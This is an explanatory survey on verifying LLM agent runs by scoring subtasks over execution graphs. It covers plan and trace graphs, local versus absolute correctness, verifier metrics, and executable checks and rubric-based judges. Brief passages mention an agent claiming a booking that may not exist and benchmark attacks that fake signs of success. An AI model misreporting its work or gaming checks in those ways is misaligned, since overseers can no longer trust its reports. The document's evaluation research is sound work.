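# Verifying multi-step LLM agents by scoring subtasks over execution graphs

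## What does it mean to verify an agent subtask by subtask?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file. The program executes it and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as a controller that turns a person's intent into procedures in code repositories, browsers, company systems or robots.

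Verifying an agent means deciding whether a particular run did what the user asked. The evidence includes the trace, which is the record of the run, and the result, which may be an answer in words or a change in an outside system. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) writes the trace as τ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where q is the task, each a is an action, each o is the observation that came back, and T is the number of steps before the agent stopped or used up its budget. The trace and the result can conflict. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

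Most agent runs can be divided into subtasks. A subtask has its own input and output, can be judged right or wrong, and may take one action or many. One subtask depends on another when it uses the other's output. An execution graph shows the run with subtasks as nodes and dependencies as arrows. A plan graph has the same form, but someone draws it up beforehand to show what the agent should do. Verifying subtask by subtask means scoring each node and then combining the scores into a judgement on the whole task.

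### A plan for counting eggs

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) presents a framework that scores each step of an agent system with a trained classifier. The paper includes a short example plan for a question from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn per day? A planning agent splits this question into four subtasks and assigns each to a specialised agent.

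| Step | Subtask | Takes its input from | Correct run | Run with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify operands | the question | 16, 3, 4, 2 | 16, 3, 4, 2 |
| 2 | Subtract the eggs eaten | step 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | Subtract the eggs baked | steps 1 and 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | Multiply by the price | steps 1 and 3 | 18 | 16 |

The arrows run 1→2, 2→3, 1→3, 3→4 and 1→4. The last column shows the results if step 2 returns 12 instead of 13 and no other step makes an error. Step 3 subtracts 4 from 12, step 4 doubles the resulting 8, and Janet earns 16 dollars instead of 18.

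The plan is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means its arrows have a direction and no path along them returns to its starting node. Every DAG has at least one topological order, a list in which each node comes after all the nodes it depends on. The only such order for this plan is 1, 2, 3, 4, because each step needs the one before it. When two subtasks do not depend on each other, directly or through other steps, either can come first, and a verifier can check them at the same time.

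*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system for checking agents in production, goes through the nodes in topological order, so that by the time it scores a step, it has already collected the outputs that step relied on. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, scores each step. The judge receives the earlier outputs but not the earlier scores, which keeps a low score on one step from affecting the score on the next.

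### What each kind of check picks up

An end-to-end check looks only at the final answer or the final state. On the run with the slip, it compares the agent's answer, 16, with the reference answer, 18, and correctly reports a failure, but it does not show where the error began. It also needs a reference answer, which a benchmark supplies but a user with a new question usually lacks. When the task is to change something, the check inspects the files or the database instead. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, objects that such checks ignore how the agent reached the final state.

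A second error could cancel out the first. Suppose that step 3 receives 12 and subtracts 3 instead of 4. It returns 9, step 4 returns 18, and the run passes despite having two wrong steps.

A holistic judgement uses the whole trace but still produces only one verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges, includes a typical prompt. The judge receives the instruction and the full trajectory, looks for errors and inconsistencies, explains its reasoning, and ends with a single true-or-false mark. It needs no reference answer. On the egg problem, a competent judge would probably notice that 16 minus 3 is not 12, and its explanation might mention the error. But the mark covers four steps, so a program that reads only the mark can't locate the fault any better than it could with an end-to-end check.

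Subtask scoring scores every node. Step 2 had 16 and 3 and returned 12, so it fails, and we know where the error occurred. With the two cancelling errors, steps 2 and 3 both fail although the total is right. *OSWorld-Pro* applies this method to long computer sessions. The judge decides which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. There is some evidence that the instruction to look at steps matters in itself. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that read only the request and the reply missed faults that the same model caught when told to check each step.

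Anthropic's guide, by contrast, argues that checking whether an agent took particular steps in a particular order is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It is often better, the guide argues, to grade what the agent produced. For the egg problem, Sung and colleagues also print a solution that adds 3 and 4 to get 7, then subtracts 7 from 16. It reaches 9 eggs and 18 dollars without ever producing the number 13, so a verifier that requires a 13 would fail a correct run. This objection applies to scoring a run against a fixed plan, but much less to checking whether each step the agent actually performed is sound. Anthropic itself recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, so that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately.

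### Right given its inputs, or right for the task

In the run with the single slip, step 3 received 12 and 4 and returned 8. The subtraction is correct, but the number of eggs Janet has left to sell is off by one.

Local correctness means that a step is right given the inputs it received, even if those inputs were wrong. Absolute correctness means that the step's output is right for the task the user set. In the run, one step fails the local standard and three fail the absolute one.

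Researchers score steps that follow an error in two ways. Guo and colleagues have their judge score a plan against the user's original request, since nothing comes before it, and score later steps, such as the choice of a tool, against the context those steps received. A step can therefore score well if it handles flawed input sensibly, but not if it makes the error worse. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent traces with a human label on each of 8,509 steps. Once a step is wrong, annotators also mark every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. This rule is meant to reduce ambiguity and avoid giving credit to work that rests on an error.

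In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) label each reasoning step as correct, a native error or an accumulation error. A native error is a step with a flaw of its own. An accumulation error is a step that is valid in itself but rests on at least one incorrect premise. A correct step has neither fault. To assign the labels, a language model first finds the premises of each step and checks the step's logic against those premises alone. A search through the graph of steps and premises then finds the valid steps that rest on incorrect ones.

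| Step | Output | Local | Absolute | Label in Mukherjee and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 3, 4, 2 | right | right | correct |
| 2 | 12 | wrong | wrong | native error |
| 3 | 8 | right | wrong | accumulation error |
| 4 | 16 | right | wrong | accumulation error |

The better standard depends on what the label is for. An engineer repairing the system needs the local standard, since steps 3 and 4 need no repair, but someone about to use the figure of 8 eggs needs the absolute standard.

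In practice the distinction is harder to maintain than the table suggests, partly because it depends on what the judge reads. A judge of step 3 that receives only 12 and 4 can apply only the local standard. If it also receives the original question, it can work out that 13 eggs should have remained. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, gives the judge the same information the agent had when it took the step, with nothing from later in the run and no verdicts on earlier steps. A judge with that information could mark step 3 correct or incorrect unless its prompt specified which standard to apply.

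Missing inputs complicate this further. In Sung and colleagues' example of a failed egg plan, the first subtraction does not work out the remaining eggs, and they mark steps 2, 3 and 4 all as failed. One of their criteria for arithmetic steps is whether the context is enough to solve the subtask, and a step that never received its number cannot meet it. So a missing value can make later steps fail even under a fairly local standard, whereas those steps can still pass if they receive a plausible wrong value like 12.

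### From grading mathematics to grading agents

The practice of grading steps came out of work on training models to do mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training a model on GSM8K problems with feedback on the final answer alone and with feedback on the reasoning that leads to it. The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers. When a reward model (a model trained to score candidate solutions) picked the best of many attempts, the model trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and the model trained to imitate human solutions got 14.8% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. At least one step was wrong in 12.4% of the correct answers from the answer-trained model, compared with 4.4% for the imitation-trained model. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if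 both human raters must object to a step and 22.8% if one is enough.

Their annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. This is a blunt form of the absolute standard because, without a graph, even later steps that had nothing to do with the mistake are counted as incorrect.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems. A reward model trained on those labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems and clearly beat one trained on final answers. Because the two models had learned from different data, they also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback varied, and step-level feedback again did better. They stopped labelling at the first incorrect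 step, which avoids the question of how to treat the steps after it. They also noted that a grader that checks only the answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches it by wrong reasoning, as with the cancelling egg slips.

In both studies the step labels were used to train models. Guo and colleagues describe their own work as extending the idea to the assessment of agents' runs, with expert annotation as the ground truth. The egg plan is close to the easiest case for subtask scoring because every node has one correct number. Agent actions are harder to score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and that work on step-level rewards for agents has to estimate it from how the run eventually turns out. Fan and colleagues add that an agent cannot undo sending the wrong email or deleting a file, whereas a mathematician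 can often backtrack. They also found that labeling steps only as right or wrong was not enough, so their labels include a neutral one for reasonable steps that bring little or no progress, such as opening a valid web address and getting an error page.

### How researchers measure a verifier

Six measures recur in the literature. For a verifier that flags failing steps, recall is the share of failing steps it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound steps it flags.

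A verifier's recall depends on how the steps are labeled. On the egg run with the single slip, a local verifier flags only step 2. Its recall is 1 out of 1 against local human labels but 1 out of 3 against absolute labels, although neither the verifier nor the annotator has made an error. Recall figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies label propagated failures (steps that fail because of a wrong input) the same way. The effect may be large, since Guo and colleagues attribute 63% of the step failures in their 450 test cases to upstream errors.

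Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but their kappa was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance.

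The remaining measures apply to a verifier that gives each run i a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)², so lower is better. A failed run with a confidence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81, and a verifier that always gives 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

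Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with the observed success rate. Runs are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its success rate, weighted by the number of runs in the bin. King and colleagues use ten bins with roughly equal numbers of runs. A low ECE alone does not make a verifier useful. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks, a verifier that assigns 0.7 to every run has an ECE of about zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives successful and failed runs the same score.

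## How is an agent's run turned into a graph?

The egg problem included its graph, but a real run leaves a list of messages and tool calls in the order they happened. That order does not show whether a later step used anything from an earlier one. A planning model can write the graph's nodes and arrows before the run, a program can infer them from the trace afterwards, or a benchmark designer can specify in advance which states a correct run must reach.

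These graphs would look quite different for a small task described in *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent audits an expense claim. The agent needs the claimed amount from a spreadsheet, the payable amount from a photograph of a receipt and the reimbursement rule from a policy document. A plan graph might have three independent reading steps, with an arrow from each to a comparison and another from there to the decision. A graph of the run itself might have a dozen nodes, including a failed attempt to read the receipt. A graph of required states would leave out the agent's actions and list what it has to establish, such as the receipt's total.

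### Plan graphs

For agents that call tools, *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each node of a plan graph as a pair vᵢ = (tᵢ, sᵢ), where tᵢ is a tool and sᵢ is a sentence describing the step. A separate graph of the tools has an arrow from one tool to another only if the first returns a type of data that the second accepts, so an arrow in the plan that is missing from the tool graph cannot work.

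*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a plan by majority vote over several drafts from a language model, though asking for a single plan would be simpler. The model receives the user's instruction, the catalogue of tools and some facts about the starting state, and writes about six candidate graphs of milestones, the operations that a run has to carry out. A program discards any candidate that names a nonexistent tool, contains a cycle or passes a value of the wrong type. The final graph keeps each milestone and arrow that appears in more than half of the remaining candidates. The vote is meant to leave only the steps that every sensible strategy needs, without those specific to one strategy.

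The program then deletes every arrow that a longer path makes redundant, an operation called transitive reduction. On the egg plan, it would delete 1→3 and 1→4 and leave the chain 1→2→3→4. This preserves the order of the steps, but the arrows no longer show that step 3 takes the number 4 from step 1. Shi and colleagues record that in a separate list of parameter bindings.

A plan can also go out of date during the run. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that splits computer tasks among several agents and redraws its graph as it goes. The paper reports that on most of its four benchmarks, the majority of tasks needed at least one new plan. A verifier that relied on the first plan would use the wrong graph most of the time. The system in *When to Use Subagents* (2026) adds arrows during the run. Each agent writes down its result when it finishes, and another agent fetches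 that result only when it reaches a step that needs it, which creates the arrow. This should also give a verifier direct evidence of which agent used which result.

### Graphs rebuilt from the trace

AgentEval, by Guo and colleagues, builds its graph mainly from the trace. They define an evaluation DAG as G = (V, E, τ, M), where V is the set of steps the agent took and E is the set of arrows between them. The function τ labels each step as one of five types: planning, tool selection, parameter generation, execution or synthesis (writing an answer from the results). M gives each step the quality measures that suit its type. Each node also carries the context it received from its parents, its own output and, where one exists, a reference answer.

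One tool call can take up three of these nodes. To read the receipt, for example, the audit agent chooses a text-recognition tool, fills in the file name and runs the tool. Separate nodes let an engineer tell whether the agent chose a bad tool or gave a good tool the wrong file name. Teams can also add their own node types, such as one for retrieving something from memory.

AgentEval can also compare the graph of a run with a schema, which is the graph that the engineers expect the workflow to follow. The comparison shows missing steps and unexpected branches. In a four-month pilot, runs that departed from the schema failed 2.1 times as often as runs that followed it. Guo and colleagues report this only as an association, since an agent may have good reason to leave the expected path when a tool returns something surprising. A departure is therefore a reason to inspect a run, but not enough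 evidence to mark it as failed.

About 12% of the traces from the three workflows were not DAGs. Retry loops accounted for 8% and dynamic branching, where the agent chose its route during the run, for 4%. Suppose the audit agent runs text recognition on the receipt, gets nonsense, rotates the image and runs the tool again. A simple drawing of this would have an arrow from the reading step back to itself. AgentEval unrolls the loop by giving each attempt its own node, in sequence, and treats the output of the latest attempt as the step's result. For a branch, it uses the timestamps to work out which path the agent took. When neither method works, which happened in 0.8% of traces, it scores the steps without a graph and flags the trace for a person to review.

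The rule about the latest attempt suits an agent that retries until it succeeds. But if an agent made a second reading, found it worse and went back to the first, the rule would attach its later steps to the second reading instead of the first.

Reconstruction failed far more often outside the company's own workflows. Guo and colleagues tried it on 120 traces from τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customer service, and 80 from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software. It failed on 21 of the 200. In eight of the failures, agents handed work to each other without declaring a dependency. Another seven had loops that ran past the limit of five attempts, and six had deeply nested conditions.

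To find out where the approach stops being useful, they randomly converted a growing share of DAG traces into traces with loops and branches. Recall fell from 0.89 on the original data to 0.83 when 30% of traces were not DAGs and to 0.78 at 50%. At about 60%, the advantage over scoring the same steps without a graph shrank to less than five percentage points. They estimate that the share of traces that are not DAGs is 8–15% for agents that call tools in sequence, 25–35% for coding agents that edit and test in loops, 40–60% for groups of cooperating agents, and 60–80% for agents that search a tree of possible actions. They inferred the last two ranges from the agents' designs and did not measure them.

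So the limit is rough, and it comes from short runs. The traces averaged between 3.8 and 6.1 steps, depending on the workflow, and came from agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both 2024 models. The 27 newer models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged between about 15 and 106 tool calls per task, depending on the model and the type of task. How well unrolling works on runs of that length is an open question.

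### Graphs of required states

A benchmark author knows the task in advance and can specify conditions that must hold along the way. An early example is *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from July 2024 with 120 tasks for agents that operate an Ubuntu desktop and an Android phone. Each node in its graph is a checkpoint, a state the device has to reach, with a function that returns 1 if the current state meets the condition and 0 if not. An arrow from one checkpoint to another means the program tests the second only after the first has passed.

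The evaluator runs alongside the agent. At the start, the active checkpoints are those with no incoming arrows. After every action, the evaluator tests all the active checkpoints. When one passes, any checkpoint whose predecessors have now all passed becomes active, and the evaluator tests again until no more pass.

This allows for several valid routes, because checkpoints on parallel branches can pass in either order and each test checks only the state of the device. If the task is to edit a file, the program checks that the agent edited and saved it, regardless of whether the agent used a graphical editor or the command line.

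CRAB builds the graphs for 104 of its 120 tasks from 36 subtask templates. Each template has typed inputs and outputs and its own small graph of one to four checkpoints. An arrow can join one subtask to another if the first one's output has the type that the second needs as input. The other 16 tasks were written by hand.

Along with the usual success rate, Xu and colleagues report a completion ratio, which divides the checkpoints a run has passed by all the checkpoints in the task's graph. One of their tasks asks the agent to open a shopping site, search for T-shirts, download the pages of the top ten items and write a script that extracts the details into a table. If each part were one node, an agent that did everything except the script would have a completion ratio of 3/4 but a success score of 0. The ratio also showed a difference between two systems with the same success rate. A single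 GPT-4o agent and a team of GPT-4o agents divided by device both succeeded on 14.17% of tasks, but the single agent completed 38.01% of the nodes and the team 33.34%. Because every node counts equally, the ratio also depends on how finely the task's author divided each part.

CRAB still fails a run that misses any checkpoint, even if the agent found a good way around it. Liu and colleagues relax this requirement in TAE-Bench, the 2026 benchmark that contains tasks like the expense audit. Each of its 191 tasks has an evidence graph. Each node pairs a claim (a fact, rule, intermediate result or required state) with a check that a program can run on the agent's tool outputs. An arrow means that one claim supports another. A claim can match before its parents do, and a run doesn't have to cover the whole graph. For example, if a task requires only a grand total, an agent may add everything up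 directly and never produce the subtotals in the reference solution. A separate checker decides whether the final result is right.

Building these graphs takes a lot of human work. Several people solve each task independently. They then pool the evidence they used, merge duplicates, split compound facts and work backwards from the required result to find omissions. The collection has 11,846 nodes, or about 62 per task, and 25,738 arrows. By comparison, CRAB averages 4.2 checks per task.

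After a run, a program labels each tool call as effective, redundant, a repeat or an error. A call is effective if it finds a listed claim for the first time or prepares for a call that does, such as by cropping a receipt before the agent reads it. To find these preparatory calls, the program traces which call used which file and builds a second graph from the trace, in addition to the one that people wrote. On one task that both models solved, two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three steps produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fifteen.

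Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that the agent understood or used what it saw, and that a finite graph may leave out useful exploration. In one case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved a hard geometry problem in 35 calls by testing candidate shapes against an image, but only 8 of those calls were matched and counted as effective.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, doesn't use dependency edges between checkpoints. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and the evaluator tests the final state against all of them in no fixed order, so that different solution paths can earn credit. As a result, the score doesn't show which checkpoints depended on which.

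Researchers can also build a graph from recorded demonstrations. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that older adults made in their own words. For 119 tasks that were too private or unstable to run live, such as payments and ride-hailing, the researchers had people carry out each task in more than one way and merged the matching screens into a graph. Each node is a screen, and each arrow is an action that leads to the next screen. An agent passes if its actions follow arrows to the final node. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 70.0% of the live tasks but only 27.7% of the graph-based ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap has no single explanation, but Zhan and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from the graphs, because a live agent can recover by another path, whereas an agent tested on a graph must match an arrow with every action.

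| Graph | Who draws it | A node is | An arrow from A to B means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan graph, Hao and colleagues | a planning model, before the run | an intended tool call | B follows A and may need its output |
| Milestone graph, Shi and colleagues | a model and a majority vote, before the run | an operation the run must carry out | B counts only after A |
| Evaluation DAG, Guo and colleagues | a program, from the trace | a step the agent took | B received A's output |
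| Checkpoint graph, Xu and colleagues | the benchmark's authors | a state of the device | the program tests B only after A passes |
| Evidence graph, Liu and colleagues | people who solved the task | a claim with a check | A supports B |
| Task graph, Zhan and colleagues | a program, from human demonstrations | a screen | an action leads from A to B |

The property in the last column limits what a verifier can do with each graph. A verifier can trace a wrong value back to its source only if the arrows record which step received which output. An arrow that only sets the order of two steps may connect steps that share no data.

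### How large a node should be, and what its judge should read

In *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the choice of node can vary along two dimensions. The method is designed to check written reasoning, such as mathematical solutions, rather than agents, but the same choices come up when a verifier judges an agent's steps.

One dimension is granularity, the size of the unit being judged. A unit can be as small as an atomic node, a single operation that can't usefully be split further, or as large as a block, such as a whole paragraph of an argument. The second dimension is contextual scope, how much earlier material the verifier reads. Minimal context contains only the unit's direct premises, while inclusive context contains everything the verifier has already accepted.

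A node block is a run of consecutive nodes in topological order that belong together in meaning. Its judge needs the premises that come from outside the block:

Pred_ext(B) = (⋃ Pred(v) for all v in B) \ B

Here Pred(v) is the set of direct parents of node v, and the backslash removes the parents that lie inside the block. If steps 2 and 3 of the egg plan form a block, their parents are steps 1 and 2, and removing step 2 leaves only step 1. The judge reads the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2 and checks both subtractions at once. On the run with the slip, the judge should fail the block, but the mark alone won't show which subtraction went wrong. If the block covers the whole graph, the method becomes a holistic judgement.

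Small nodes locate an error exactly, and minimal context gives the judge fewer distractions. Both depend on dividing the text correctly and finding the right premises, which is hard in loosely written prose. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend atomic nodes and minimal context for formal proofs and calculations, and blocks with inclusive context for ordinary language. Their experiments cover one case of each kind. Their method stops at the first failure, as Lightman and colleagues' annotators did, but a verifier meant to find every fault in an agent's run has to continue past that point.

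Guo and colleagues use small nodes with nearly minimal context, and the *Counsel* dataset uses single steps with nearly inclusive context. Shi and colleagues argue for nodes they call stages, which are larger than a single step but smaller than the whole run. They say a whole run contains too much material for a judge to pin down a particular failure, while a single message lacks context, so ordinary retries and harmless observations look like faults.

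Their rule starts a milestone's stage at its immediate dominator, the last earlier node that lies on every path from the start to that milestone. The judge reads everything from the moment the run passed that node. In the expense audit, each path to the comparison goes through only one of the three readings, so the only earlier node the paths share is the start, and the judge of the comparison sees all three readings. Every path to the decision goes through the comparison, so the judge of the decision reads only what came after the comparison.

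Checking larger nodes takes fewer calls to a judge model. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the number of calls was roughly 7–21% of the number of agent steps, partly because simple rules handled the stages that looked safe. They argue against scoring single steps because of noise, but they compared the quality of their scores only with that of whole-run scores, so they did not test this argument directly.

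### Can the graph be trusted?

Even a verifier that scores every node perfectly will make mistakes if the graph is missing a node. Shi and colleagues compared their milestone graphs with graphs that experts had written for ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool-using agents. The F1 score for the choice of tool operations was 82.9%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's items that were correct, with recall, the share of the experts' items that the model found. For operations so harmful that the run should stop at once, recall was 75.3%, so the model missed about a quarter of those the experts had listed. Every graph was a valid DAG, which rules out cycles and similar defects but not missing nodes.

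The overall shape of the graphs scored 0.789 for similarity to the experts' versions, where 1 means identical. It is hard to know how good that is because, as Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorkflowPerturb*, the scores used to compare workflows often do not reflect how badly a workflow is damaged. They made 44,757 damaged variants of 4,973 correct workflows so that researchers can test such scores.

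Hao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on plans from a single model. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write plans for 500 test requests from each of four collections that come with reference plans. The table gives their results, in per cent, for plans written in one go.

| Collection | F1 for steps | F1 for arrows | Exact match, first plan | Exact match after the model revised its own plan | Exact match after GNNVerifier |
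|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (machine-learning workflows) | 79.6 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 43.8 |
| Multimedia (editing and converting files) | 85.9 | 64.4 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| DailyLife (everyday services) | 97.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 48.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraTool (a larger set of tools) | 73.1 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.8 |

The model chose the right steps much more often than it connected them correctly. Asking it to review its own plan made the results worse in all four collections. Connection errors are easy to miss because each step can look sensible by itself. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a plan makes a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other.

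Their remedy, GNNVerifier, is a graph neural network, in which each node's representation takes in information from its neighbours along the arrows. It scores the plan as a whole and estimates the risk that each node has the wrong tool and that each arrow is an unreliable link, for instance because a step is missing in between. Since labelled examples of bad plans are scarce, Hao and colleagues made their own by damaging correct ones. They swapped a tool for a similar one, deleted steps or merged several steps into one. Each plan's target score is exp(−c/τ), where c measures the total damage and τ is a constant, so an intact plan has a target of 1. When the overall score is too low, a language model may edit the plan at the risky places, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher.

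The arrows seem to matter. When Hao and colleagues replaced the network with one that does not pass information between nodes, exact matches fell to 33.0% on HuggingFace and 50.2% on Multimedia, about the same as with no verifier. But exact match is a harsh standard, because it marks a plan wrong if it differs from the reference, even if it would have worked. GNNVerifier was also trained on up to 3,000 reference plans per collection, so some of its gain may come from learning what those plans tend to look like. Even with GNNVerifier, more than half of the plans for HuggingFace and UltraTool differed from the reference.

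Benchmark makers check graphs for errors in several ways before using them. For *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark set in the game Minecraft, a model looks for cycles, missing arrows, arrows with no logical reason behind them, and milestones that are already true at the start, which would give the agent credit for doing nothing. *OrchBench* (2026) has a model judge whether a graph covers the original goal, has plausible dependencies, and avoids duplicated or missing subtasks. *When Tools Fail* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. A model draws the graph first, and a user's request is then written to fit it. A second model sees only the request and reconstructs the dependencies, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two graphs match. This guards against requests that don't fit their graphs, though both models could still make the same mistake.

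All these checks assume that a correct set of arrows exists. A dependency graph also assumes that each subtask's output is reliable and, once its parents' outputs are known, independent of everything else. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* Suppose one agent designs a database and another writes the web form that feeds it, both from the same specification, with no arrow between them. If the specification doesn't say how to write dates, one agent may put the day first and the other the month. Each output is acceptable given the specification, but the form and the database are incompatible.

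Such a graph lets subtasks run in parallel, but Yao and colleagues' method, SeqCV, runs them one after another and makes all earlier verified responses available to each. Agents write a short stretch of text at a time, and the system accepts it only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise, the system discards the stretch and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Across several reasoning and coordination tasks, accuracy was up to 30% higher than with existing agent systems. Yao and colleagues also report higher effective throughput than parallel pipelines, because the agents don't keep correcting the same misunderstanding.

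That figure is the largest gain, and it reflects the whole method, including the agreement between models, so it does not measure how much harm the missing arrows did. Missing arrows are still a problem for anyone scoring subtasks. The web form and the database will each pass if they are judged separately against the specification. A judge would have to read both outputs to notice that their dates conflict, and nothing in the graph indicates that it should.

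## How is a single subtask scored?

In the run with the slip, step 2 of the egg plan received 16 and 3 and returned 12. A program can catch this by redoing the subtraction. An LLM judge can catch it by grading the step against a rubric, a written description of what each grade means. A classifier trained on steps that people have labelled can predict whether people would call this step a failure.

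| Method | What it receives for step 2 | What it might return | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | 16, 3 and 12 | fail | the condition is too strict or too loose |
| LLM judge with a rubric | the instruction, the inputs, the answer and the rubric | 1 out of 5, with a reason | a wrong answer looks plausible |
| Trained classifier | numbers that describe the step | a 10% chance that the step is right | new steps differ from the labelled ones |

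### Checks that a program can run

For step 2, one line of Python is enough:

`assert remaining == laid - eaten`

The program compares 12 with 16 − 3 and stops with an error. The way the assertion is written also determines whether a step is judged by the local or the absolute standard. For step 3, the local check `assert for_sale == remaining - baked` passes because 12 − 4 is 8, while the absolute check `assert for_sale == 9` fails. But the absolute check requires knowing the answer in advance.

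A program tests only the condition its author wrote. `assert remaining < laid` would accept the wrong answer 12, and the original line would reject the text "13 eggs", which most people would accept. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written checks, tests whether they make either mistake. It includes valid solutions that use a different presentation or method, near misses, and attacks that fake the signs of success.

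Many agent subtasks change something in software instead of returning a number. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write checks for 33 desktop applications that read an application's state directly, for example from a settings database or a saved file. On 120 completed runs, the checks agreed with the human verdict 113 times, compared with 95 times for an LLM judge using the same checklist. The gap was smaller for single checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2% agreement, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole run.

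The judge's task was harder because it worked from screenshots and the record of actions. If an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot can look right. So part of the gap comes from the evidence available to each method.

The checks also contained mistakes. The checks and an LLM evaluator disagreed on 159 of 450 simple practice tasks, and Wei and colleagues traced 76 of these disagreements to faulty checks. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76. Agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Wei and colleagues excluded another 17 tasks because code could not fully check them. For example, a program may find an arrow in a diagram but be unable to tell whether it visibly joins the right two boxes.

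### Why a successful tool call is not enough

The easiest check is whether the tool call returned without an error. In *HyperAgent*, Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026) reject this as proof that a subtask is complete. Their agent plans each task as a DAG with nodes qᵢ = (gᵢ, τᵢ, Êᵢ, φᵢ), where gᵢ is the local goal, τᵢ lists the outputs or effects the node must produce, Êᵢ is a small set of tools that could achieve that goal, and φᵢ is the node's status.

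After running the tools, the agent compares the trace with τᵢ. It marks the node complete only if the required outputs exist and fit their expected form, or if the trace indicates that the intended effect occurred. Otherwise it keeps what it has observed and revises the rest of the plan. Suppose a node has to find which roommates still owe money. A search with the wrong dates may run without error but return an empty list, leaving the next node without the names it needs.

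Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o on AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps for email, payments and similar tasks. For one experiment, they wrote "completion contracts" by hand, listing the outputs and effects expected of each subtask. They did this before running either of the two agents they were comparing, so neither agent's behaviour could influence the standard. A subtask counted as complete only if observations from the run or verified changes in the apps supported its contract. The experiments compare agents but don't measure how often the agent's own completion test is right.

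### Judges with a rubric for each type of step

AgentEval, by Guo and colleagues, gives each of its five step types its own quality measures. The last column shows Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judge and people on each measure.

| Type of step | Quality measures | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | completeness; feasibility | 0.78; 0.81 |
| Tool selection | accuracy; relevance | 0.92; 0.85 |
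| Parameter generation | correctness; completeness | 0.89; 0.87 |
| Execution | success rate; validity of the result | not listed |
| Synthesis | faithfulness; completeness; coherence | 0.80; 0.76; 0.82 |

The judge is GPT-4o. For each measure, its prompt contains a rubric from 1 to 5 and five graded examples spanning that range, and the judge must reason before grading. For tool selection, a 5 means the best available tool, and a 4 means a valid tool when a better one exists. A 3 means the right category of tool but a poor choice within it. A 2 means the wrong category, though the tool may still produce something useful, and a 1 means a tool that cannot do the job.

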